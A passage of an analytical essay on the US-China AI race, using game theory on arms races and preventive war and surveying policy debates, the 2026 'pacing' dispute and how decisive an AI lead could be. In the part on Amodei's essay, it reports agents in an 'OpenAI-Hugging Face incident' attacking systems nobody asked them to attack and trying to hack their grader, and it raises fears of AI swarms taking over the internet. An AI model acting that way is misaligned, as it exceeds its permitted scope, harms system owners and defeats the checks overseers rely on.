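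So rarity matters a lot when rivals can talk, although it was no help without talks. But talks also leave some trusting states exposed. Baliga and Sjöström show that this is unavoidable, because any talks that sometimes prevent an arms race must also let the most aggressive states sometimes arm against peaceful ones. Their example is the naval agreement of 1935, which limited Germany's fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's and which Hitler did not intend to respect.

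Talks can also fail because both sides ignore what they hear and arm as before. Even when both sides listen, talks work only if a side gains little by being the only one to arm. If the gain is large enough that arming is attractive whatever the rival does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and talking is useless. A decisive weapon might well offer its owner a large gain. Norland's advisers have described the weapon only as something to fear in Vesria's hands, but if they would also like Norland to be the only one with it, Vesria has good reason to disbelieve anything their diplomats say.

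Other measures can support the talks. Jervis recommends inspection, which gives warning of cheating, and splitting a large bargain into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other breaks its word. Both are better suited to missiles than to a breakthrough that one laboratory might make in a single year.

### Attacking before the balance shifts

Two frightened states may also go to war, which is worse than an expensive stalemate and harder to explain, because wars destroy things that both sides want. James Fearon argues in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that there are nearly always settlements that rational states would both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fight anyway is that they cannot trust each other to keep to a settlement later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

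Suppose that Norland and Vesria share a province that yields 100 a year, and that only the next two years matter. A war would cost each side 10, and the winner would keep the whole province. If they fought today, Norland would have a 70 per cent chance of winning, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to Norland and 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 to Vesria. In peace they have 200 to divide, which is enough to leave both better off than war would.

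Now suppose Vesria is about to grow much stronger, and by next year Norland's chance of winning will be only 10 per cent. Vesria could then get 80 by fighting, so it will leave Norland no more than 20. Even if Vesria gives up its entire share this year, Norland ends up with at most 120, which is less than the 130 it expects from attacking now. Vesria would willingly promise Norland 35 next year to avoid the war, but Norland knows that Vesria will have no reason to keep the promise once it is strong.

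Only a large, fast shift has this effect. With these numbers, attacking makes sense only if Norland's chance of winning will fall below 20 per cent. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks, which Fearon had treated as separate kinds of commitment problem.

A small chance of such a shift is much less dangerous than a certain one, unless leaders treat it as certain. Suppose the shift is only 1 per cent likely, the two states otherwise split the province 70 to 30 each year, and Norland would get 10 next year if the shift happened. Waiting is then worth about 139 to Norland, so it should not attack. If its leaders apply Cheney's rule and treat the shift as certain, waiting seems to be worth at most 120, and they go to war. Even leaders who use the correct odds would choose differently if the possible loss were large enough. If the shift would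 mean subjugation, and Norland rated that as a loss of more than about 930, a 1 per cent chance would make attacking look better, provided the attack carried no comparable risk.

In this example, Vesria's growth happens without Vesria choosing it. But Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that a state chooses to make. If Norland can see those investments perfectly, there should be no war, because Vesria won't start a dangerous programme that it knows would bring an attack.

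If Norland cannot see into Vesria's laboratories, however, Vesria may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret and announce it when it is too late to attack. Norland knows this and may strike without conclusive evidence. Vesria cannot easily protect itself by building nothing, because if Norland became confident enough of Vesria's innocence to rule out an attack, Vesria could safely start building. The fear of a secret programme therefore never quite goes away, and some of the attacks it causes will hit states that were building nothing, as happened to Iraq in 2003.

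Uncertainty can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* considers states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and concludes that models predict too much war when they assume states foresee these shifts. A state may attack because it does not know what a rival is hiding, but it may wait if it does not know how much stronger the rival will become. A state that fears a rival's breakthrough is uncertain about both. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* nevertheless expects commitment problems to create a significant risk of war before any state reaches superintelligence.

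### When restraint is the mistake

Most of the reasoning so far assumes that the rival is probably frightened rather than greedy. Jervis calls this the spiral model, which *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises as competition between states that seek only security. Under the opposing deterrence model, wars happen because nobody has done enough to discourage an aggressor. The two models lead to opposite policies, because building the weapon makes Vesria more dangerous if it is frightened, while holding back makes it more dangerous if it wants to dominate its neighbours.

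Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their 2004 paper cannot settle whether distrust causes conflict, because it assumes that distrust is the likely cause. Their model shows how frightened states can end up in an arms race, but it isn't evidence that any particular rival is frightened. They also concede that arms races might prevent wars by making an attack too damaging to the attacker. Their model cannot test this because it has no second stage in which either state could attack.

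Jervis, a leading theorist of the security dilemma, warned against seeing it everywhere. Many British leaders blamed the First World War on mutual fear, so they were inclined to believe that Hitler had limited grievances that a fairer settlement would satisfy. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with the status quo, but Jervis writes that against Hitler it "helped destroy Europe".

The more Norland would lose by wrongly trusting Vesria, the surer of Vesria it needs to be. In the example where arming costs 0.5 and d is 1.1, it makes sense for Norland to hold back if it is at least 56 per cent sure that Vesria will do the same. If d is 50, it has to be more than 99 per cent sure. No government is that sure of a rival, so anyone who accepts that the advantage would be decisive will nearly always find the deterrence model more persuasive, whatever the evidence about Vesria's intentions.

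Rivals can still get better evidence of each other's intentions. Kydd discussed how a state's early arms decisions can show its rival whether it is greedy. Restraint can earn trust if a greedy state would be unwilling to imitate it. *Hedging for Better Bets* finds that a declining state can make a rising state's cooperation a more reliable signal by adopting limited containment short of war, which reduces the rising state's incentive to fake cooperation. Some toughness can therefore help build trust, which fits poorly with both the spiral model and the deterrence model. In the paper's model, the declining state rationally starts a preventive war only if it knows that the rising state's goals conflict with its own.

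Toughness can also work. If both sides dread an all-out confrontation more than being exploited, Jervis notes, they are playing a third game, Chicken, in which a state gives way once it is convinced that its rival will not. Baliga and Sjöström (2019) conclude in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* that hostility provokes hostility if conflict brings few losses and moving first brings a large advantage, and that otherwise it tends to make the rival back down. A weapon that could disable an army in an afternoon would let whoever struck first fight with few losses, so threats would provoke hostility in this case. That might change if the victim could still retaliate.

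That ability to retaliate, or just to survive, is useful under either model. Jervis argues that a state able to withstand being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of arming at the first ambiguous sign of danger. The scientists who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the United States was in this position. Improving the rival's protection can also help. Around 1960 some American analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviets put their missiles in hardened sites. Schelling compares such rivals to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the safe, and says that if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

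Jervis adds that the protection must not also serve as a means of attack. A state that is safe because it could crush everyone else frightens its neighbours as much as ever. But if Norland can disperse its forces or shield them from the new weapon, it loses less if only Vesria has the weapon. Vesria can protect itself the same way without threatening Norland. In the evenly spread example, lowering d from 1.1 to 0.9 on both sides cuts the share of states that arm from all to one in six.

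## Who makes the argument about AI, and how likely do they say the danger is?

Norland's advisers had an estimate of one in a hundred. People who make the argument about AI seldom give a figure, and many write as if the danger were likely.

### From Oxford to the White House

Some of the people who shaped American policy on AI and China had studied the subject with Bostrom's circle. Jason Matheny researched threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded, before moving to Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing a WIRED report, names Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra among those whose work led to the Biden administration's October 2022 controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

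OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later. According to Transformer, three ideas then became popular in policy circles: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage". In an essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, one writer says that learning Bostrom's phrase helped them make sense of Silicon Valley's views, though they doubt the idea.

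Bostrom had been more careful than some of his readers. He thought the first project would probably gain such an advantage if AI went from roughly human level to superintelligence within days or weeks. If the transition took decades, he expected several projects to advance together.

Aschenbrenner dropped most of the conditions. "Superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage," he wrote in *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*. But he says only that it "seems likely" the advantage would defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and "plausible" that a lead of a few months would be enough.

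His forecast about the technology is confident, but his case that China would compete rests on worst-case planning about its intentions. In 2024 he rated Chinese models as no better than those of second-tier American companies, and wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party recognized the importance of AGI. He allowed that the Chinese government might be incompetent or might stifle AI with regulation, but would not count on either. He concluded that the United States should "operate under the assumption that we will face a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". The Air Force did something similar in 1960, when it based its missile forecasts on what it presumed Soviet leaders wanted.

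That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The commissioners meant the name as praise for the original project's speed and scale, but that project spent its last two years racing against a German programme that barely existed.

### What "winning" means under Trump

The Trump administration still describes a race, but for a different prize. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI". The plan also predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", in a passage quoted by American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy. Those benefits could be very large without allowing any country to dictate to a nuclear-armed rival.

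Several officials rejected the idea that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of the administration's AI policy, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". This definition makes the race a contest for market share, which can justify selling chips to China. Those sales would be reckless if the first country to reach AGI were going to rule the others.

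Members of Congress have been more willing to talk about AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that China was making an "all-out push to dominate AGI" (Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*). Beall (2025) told the same committee that the world "could be facing an existential crisis" if any nation, "particularly a hostile nation", developed superintelligence under present conditions, a warning that also covers the United States.

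In 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, became the most prominent official to make this argument. In May, while American and Chinese delegations were discussing safeguards for the most powerful models, he said that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to *US is 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), an article on a senator's website. "Biggest" could mean the most likely risk or the most damaging one.

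Outside government, the claims range from warnings to forecasts. Waller, in *AI is America's strategic asset China plans to dominate*, writes that falling behind "may mean never catching up". Dmitri Alperovitch, a security analyst, thinks that whoever has the best models "will likely" win the century (Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*). In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei called China the country with "the greatest likelihood of surpassing the United States" in AI, which compares China with other countries but gives no estimate of how likely it is to overtake.

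The table sets out how strongly each of the main texts puts its claim. The last row comes from Amodei's September essay, discussed below.

| Text | What a lead would bring | What it says about a rival getting there |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2014 | World domination, if the last step is fast | Depends on how close the projects are |
| Situational Awareness, 2024 | "Will" be decisive | Assume an all-out Chinese effort |
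| US-China Commission's recommendation, 2024 | Not stated | A race is under way |
| Beall, 2025 | "Could" be an existential crisis | "If any nation" succeeds |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | "Will" bring standards and broad benefits | A race is under way |
| Waller | "May" be permanent | China plans to dominate |
| Alperovitch, 2026 | "Will likely" win the century | China is about seven months behind |
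| Amodei, September 2026 | "Will" allow military domination | Possible if democracies slow too much |

None of these passages gives a probability that China gets there first, or that its lead would be decisive. Alperovitch comes closest with "likely". The nearest term on Sherman Kent's scale is "probable", about 75 per cent, but Kent's colleagues could not agree on what such words meant.

### Two arguments with one conclusion

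There are really two arguments here, and they need different answers.

Aschenbrenner makes roughly the high-probability version of the argument, in which superintelligence is probably coming within years, whoever has it will dominate, and China has a serious chance of being first. If he is right about the facts, he doesn't need Cheney's rule, because ordinary expected value would justify heavy spending against a danger that likely, provided the spending reduced it.

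In the low-probability version of the argument, governments should prepare for a decisive breakthrough because nobody can rule one out. Mitre's testimony to the Senate and Chorev and Predd's advice to assume the worst are both examples. But Mitre asked officials to plan, and Chorev and Predd wanted a government ready to change its strategy. People who argue from a small or unknown chance mostly ask for a hedge, while those who want a race mostly think the danger is likely. Hardly anyone argues quite as Norland's advisers do, that a one-in-a-hundred chance justifies doing "whatever it costs".

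An objection to one version can therefore fail to apply to the other. Calling the argument a Pascal's mugging doesn't answer Aschenbrenner, because he doesn't think the chance is tiny. Showing that China is probably not trying to build AGI seriously weakens his case, but people who hold the low-probability version already accept that the danger is unlikely and will only lower their estimate. Doubts that racing would help, and concerns that it would create dangers of its own, count against both versions.

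The argument goes wrong when an advocate defends the danger as merely possible and then asks for the budget that a near-certainty would deserve. Aschenbrenner does something like this in his passage on China. He uses evidence about chips and power stations to argue that China can compete, but supports the premise that it will compete with a remark about what he wouldn't count on.

A third argument for competing doesn't assume that either side can gain a decisive advantage. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* describes an "indefinite" race with no finish line, in which relative position matters at every point and either side can reverse a loss. Someone who believes this has reason to keep up for as long as the rivalry lasts, but no special reason to rush.

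### The pacing dispute of 2026

All of these positions collided between July and September 2026, when people inside the leading AI companies asked for a way to slow down.

The first step was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of those companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI research.

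They asked for the ability to have a slowdown later, not for one now, much like the option Sunstein recommends buying against irreversible harms. Leo Gao of OpenAI said more bluntly, in a personal comment, that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His post had 172 million views when Mok (2026) reproduced it nine days later in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

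In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

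He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

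He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk that something would go seriously wrong.

The essay also contains the decisive-advantage argument. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He warned that if those projects pulled ahead and kept control of their AI, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", perhaps with AI-run drones. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment.

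OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. The state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Two days later the newspaper quoted Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the goal of containing China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). This is the kind of problem Jervis described, because the chip controls that would make it safer for Americans to slow down also made the offer look hostile in Beijing.

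Critics in Washington objected that the plan conceded too much. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China. President Trump posted that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump and called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage". Laffin (2026), in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, reached a similar conclusion out of despair, arguing that Americans no longer share the morality that regulation requires, so the realistic course is to beat China and pray that the catastrophes are small.

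Leavy's version of the argument involves two races, one to reach superintelligence first and another to supply the open models that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead in the second, since users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei's plan might well hurt American open models, but Leavy's evidence concerns downloads, and a lead in downloads would not let China dominate anyone militarily.

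Other replies accepted the rivalry but questioned how great the danger of falling behind was. Hal Brands argued that the United States could slow down and stay ahead, but needed to make a serious effort to get matching restraint from China (AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026)). Bauschard, who agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, complained that Amodei never said what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. He also found it inconsistent that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes that the same systems in China will obey their government.

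Amodei had partly covered himself on the last point, since he said that Chinese projects would run the same risks of losing control and might only "even if they avoid those risks" go on to dominate. The missing lengths of time are a bigger problem. If democracies may slow only by the size of their lead, the plan depends on how large that lead is, and estimates differ enormously:

| Estimate by | American lead |
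|---|---|
| Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* | Two to three months, down from 12 to 14 |
| Washington Examiner, May 2026 | About seven months |
| Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on AI leadership in 2028 | 12 to 24 months, if Washington acts to secure it |
| Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* | About nine times China's computing power for AI |

By the Asia Society's figure, Amodei's rule would gain two or three months, a fraction of the year or two he wanted. His plan works only if something like Anthropic's own figure is right, and that figure depends on the tighter chip controls he also asked for. Parrack, of the research group Forethought, thinks months are the wrong measure. He argues that as AI takes over AI research, more computing power means more artificial researchers and more experiments at once, so a country with nine times as much as its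 rival could slow down for a while and still outpace it. He acknowledges that this could fail if China pooled its chips and American companies did not, or if the export controls broke down.

In November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He also welcomed a new hotline through which the United States and China can report AI incidents. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei and his loudest critics agree that China must not get ahead, but they disagree about how much of the lead over China can safely be given up. Aschenbrenner had also proposed in 2024 to "cash in" some of that lead for safety.

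### How soon?

People who build AI tend to expect AGI soon. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner tentatively put it at around 2027. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the leading companies were "very close" to AI that could outdo the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Krishnan's claim that events had disproved predictions of imminent AGI is hard to reconcile with these views, or with the acceleration Amodei described.

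The joint statement was more guarded. Its signatories wrote that the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that it was hard to predict how much that would speed up progress. Neither the statement nor Zhao's comment gives a date or a probability.

Forecasts like these address only the first of the five assumptions, that the breakthrough is possible and near. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of AGI within a few years and another gives 20 per cent. Suppose also that China would have a one in four chance of getting there first, and that its lead would then have a one in two chance of being decisive. The chance of a decisive Chinese lead is 7.5 per cent on the first forecast and 2.5 per cent on the second. If China's chance of being first were one in fifty instead, the first forecast would give 0.6 per cent. The size of the danger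 can therefore depend at least as much on China's chance of being first as on how soon AGI is likely to arrive.

### Is China racing to AGI?

In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, which started much of the American alarm. But Transformer reports that the more recent AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive statement of its AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* likewise concludes that Chinese policymakers are pursuing a general-purpose technology, not AGI.

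Spending follows a similar pattern. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026 alone. Beijing also has not moved to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state-led attempt at AGI.

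Published plans are weak evidence about a secret programme. Biopreparat, for example, worked on Soviet biological weapons while posing as a pharmaceutical organisation. China's low spending could also reflect American chip controls and a shortage of capital more than a lack of ambition, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But training the largest models takes huge data centres and many chips, which are harder to hide than biological weapons production. No such concentration of computing power is visible, which should make a hidden state project seem less likely, though still possible. The failure to find launch sites in 1960 should have lowered estimates of the Soviet missile force in the same way.

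Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy, "fast follow", that fits most of this evidence. China would work to catch up in chipmaking, stay close behind in models and try to win in applications, where its manufacturing gives it an edge. A fast follower isn't trying to be first, but it could end up first if the leader stopped for long enough or let its models be stolen. The strategy therefore doesn't rule out Amodei's worry, though Krishnamoorthi's "all-out push" looks wrong on the public evidence.

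Beijing could also change its mind, and American policy may affect whether it does. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when America's AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about dominance made life very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards.

### Who gains from the race story

According to Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep pace. One official decided that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warned senators in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese companies. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would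 let China take the lead. Sacks told the magazine, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." When the Trump administration asked for comments on its Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in every request, including one for looser copyright rules for training data.

The money involved is large. Palantir, which warned that either America or its adversaries would own AI, won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion. Soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman said that on the American side the race is "a rationalization of policy" that comes after the fact.

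These interests differ, however, and each company's view of how to beat China matches what it sells. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. Chhabra, who had moved from the White House to Anthropic, told the Senate that chips were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra (2025)). Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology.

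Critics have accused Anthropic of self-interest both for promoting the AI race and for wanting to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown might suit it, though he allows that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Both charges may be fair, but they don't help anyone decide whether the company's claims are true, because critics can accuse it of self-interest whatever it says.

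An interested party can still be right. In 1949 the American scientists and officers who wanted a hydrogen bomb stood to advance their careers by it, but the Soviets really were building one. Ovchinnikov wanted money for biology when he persuaded Soviet leaders to back a weapons programme, and the weapons worked. A commercial motive does justify less trust in claims that only the company can check, such as Altman's about a secret Chinese project. Claims about published plans, chip output and data centres can be tested against evidence from people with nothing to sell. Such people are scarce, however. Transformer, for example, discloses that its own main funder also paid for two of the research organisations that it says shaped Biden's policy.

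Statements against the speaker's interest deserve somewhat more weight. The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* work for companies whose value depends on fast progress, and many of them presumably own shares. It is hard to see what most of them stood to gain by asking the government for a way to slow that progress.

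## Could a lead in AI give one state a decisive advantage?

Amodei's fear that Chinese projects could pull ahead and then dominate democracies combines several predictions. For any state to gain a decisive advantage from AI, five things would have to happen:

1. Very powerful AI arrives.
2. One state has it clearly before the others.
3. The lead lasts long enough for that state to use it.
4. The state turns its lead into military or economic dominance.
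5. Its rivals fail to stop it in time.

The chance that all five steps happen is the product of their separate chances, as long as each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. If the figures were, for illustration, 80, 60, 40, 30 and 50 per cent, the product would be 2.9 per cent, even though no step has less than a 30 per cent chance. If there is a one in four chance that the leading state is the rival a government fears, the risk to that government is about 0.7 per cent.

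Anyone who estimates each step separately, however, will miss the ways they depend on one another. In an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. A state that started this process first would be more likely to pull clear, to stay clear and to surprise its rivals with new weapons. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that powerful AI, once it arrives, sets off an explosion:

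| Step | Average | With an explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state is clearly first | 60% | 90% | 50% |
| The lead lasts | 40% | 85% | 25% |
| It brings dominance | 30% | 75% | 15% |
| Rivals fail to stop it | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Product of the four | 3.6% | 46% | 0.8% |

The true chance that the last four steps all happen is a quarter of 46 per cent plus three-quarters of 0.8 per cent, or about 12 per cent. Multiplying by the 80 per cent chance that powerful AI arrives at all gives a 9.6 per cent chance of a decisive advantage. That is more than three times the first answer, even though each step is on average as likely as before. About 95 per cent of the danger comes from the explosion.

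A chain of steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely if it leaves out other ways of completing a step. The fourth step could happen in several ways. If four independent routes to dominance each had a 10 per cent chance of working, there would be a 34 per cent chance that at least one worked.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The arrival of very powerful AI no longer looks like the most doubtful step. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now manage up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with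 checkable answers.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published the same month, OpenAI estimated that in October its AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

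AI is therefore already doing a good deal of AI research. An intelligence explosion requires more, because each improvement has to speed up research enough to bring the next one sooner. The jobs that AI does badly can hold back the rest. If AI made half of the work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, research as a whole would be less than twice as fast. But AI is getting better at those jobs too, and an explosion is much easier to take seriously than it was when Bostrom described one in 2014.

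Faster progress also makes a given lead worth more. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every seven months, a state seven months ahead has AI that can handle tasks twice as long as its rival's can. If it doubles every 3.6 months, a state with the same lead has AI that can handle tasks nearly four times as long.

### How far ahead is the United States?

The United States has the best AI models, but the size of its lead depends on the test. ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, had put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. By October, the state-run China Daily put the gap at about 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

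Then the gap seemed to open again. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are America's large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), discusses a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In that ranking, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, which is 28 per cent lower. No Chinese model is in the top ten.

The US lead appeared to grow so much in a few weeks largely because Artificial Analysis revised its test in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more questions that it keeps private. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the old version. 祁 thinks the new test is fairer because it measures whether a model can work on hard problems for a long time, and older tests may have hidden some of the gap. That seems right, so the 3 per cent figure probably makes China's position look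 better than it is. But neither score measures how many months China would need to catch up. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

Chinese companies have caught up before, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies are now trying to prevent distillation, and 祁 suspects that AI's growing role in improving itself is also helping them to pull away. If both trends continue, past rates of catching up will be a poor guide to future ones. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American leaders with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese companies. Having so many strong companies makes it hard to keep China out of AI altogether, but it does less to help China be first.

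Theft is the quickest way to close the gap. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage could make any lead short-lived, and companies in 2025 could not have stopped a determined state from stealing their models. But a thief gets the model only as it was on the day of the theft, and doesn't get the chips to run as many copies as the owner can. When progress is slow, one theft may keep a rival level for a year. In an intelligence explosion, the stolen copy would soon be out of date, and the thief would have to keep stealing or have enough computing power to continue the research alone.

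All these scores come from models that outsiders can test, and a company's best unreleased model may be much stronger. Still, on the public evidence, the United States has the best chance of a decisive lead. That should reassure Americans who fear that China will gain one first, but worry the Chinese government, which has at least as much reason as the US government to argue that a lead in AI could be decisive.

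### Wonder weapons

Mitre's testimony to the Senate subcommittee in 2025 listed first the problem that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon". His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", in which AI would exploit holes in an enemy's computer defences so well that the enemy could not retaliate in kind. He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans in the field.

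A short lead in AI would matter most for hacking, because software does not need a factory. A cyber weapon might be ready almost as soon as the model was. By contrast, suppose one state designs a perfect missile defence nine months before its rival, and each needs five years to build it. The first state then has the finished system to itself for only nine months, far less than the four years of the American atomic monopoly. A lead in AI could lengthen that period if it also sped up construction.

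But the strike Mitre described would prevent only a retaliatory cyberattack, and the victim would still have its missiles and submarines. Mitre expected such a weapon to upset the military balance "in key theaters", a much smaller advantage than being able to dictate to every rival. He also told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well had mattered more than being the first to make the breakthrough. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise expects AGI to bring military advantages but thinks people can easily overstate them, and that being first would help less than people expect.

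To dominate a nuclear power, a state would have to neutralize that power's nuclear weapons. One way would be to find and destroy them all, including those on submarines and mobile launchers, which are designed to be hard to find. A paper on AI and international security from OpenAI describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. In that scenario, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first went on patrol, the science would already be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers could have expected by the end of its working life.

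The example shows how badly a slow construction programme would fare if research sped up that much, but not that a sensor able to track every submarine is possible. Team B feared a similar breakthrough in 1976, and it has yet to happen.

The other way would be to shoot down whatever the victim launched. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner lists missile defence as one way superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent.

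### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that nuclear deterrence is still the most important element of the AGI race, more important than AGI itself. Fearon makes the most detailed case that deterrence would survive in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He intends his argument to cover everything from today's models to superintelligence.

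Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, a small country without a strong ally was helpless against a determined great power. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, but nobody can safely invade it because some of its weapons might survive an attack. America's enormous superiority also hasn't forced North Korea to stop building bombs. Fearon says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war, than a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. The weaker side may bid higher if it cares more about the outcome.

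AI could end this state of affairs only by making possible either a first strike that disarms the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

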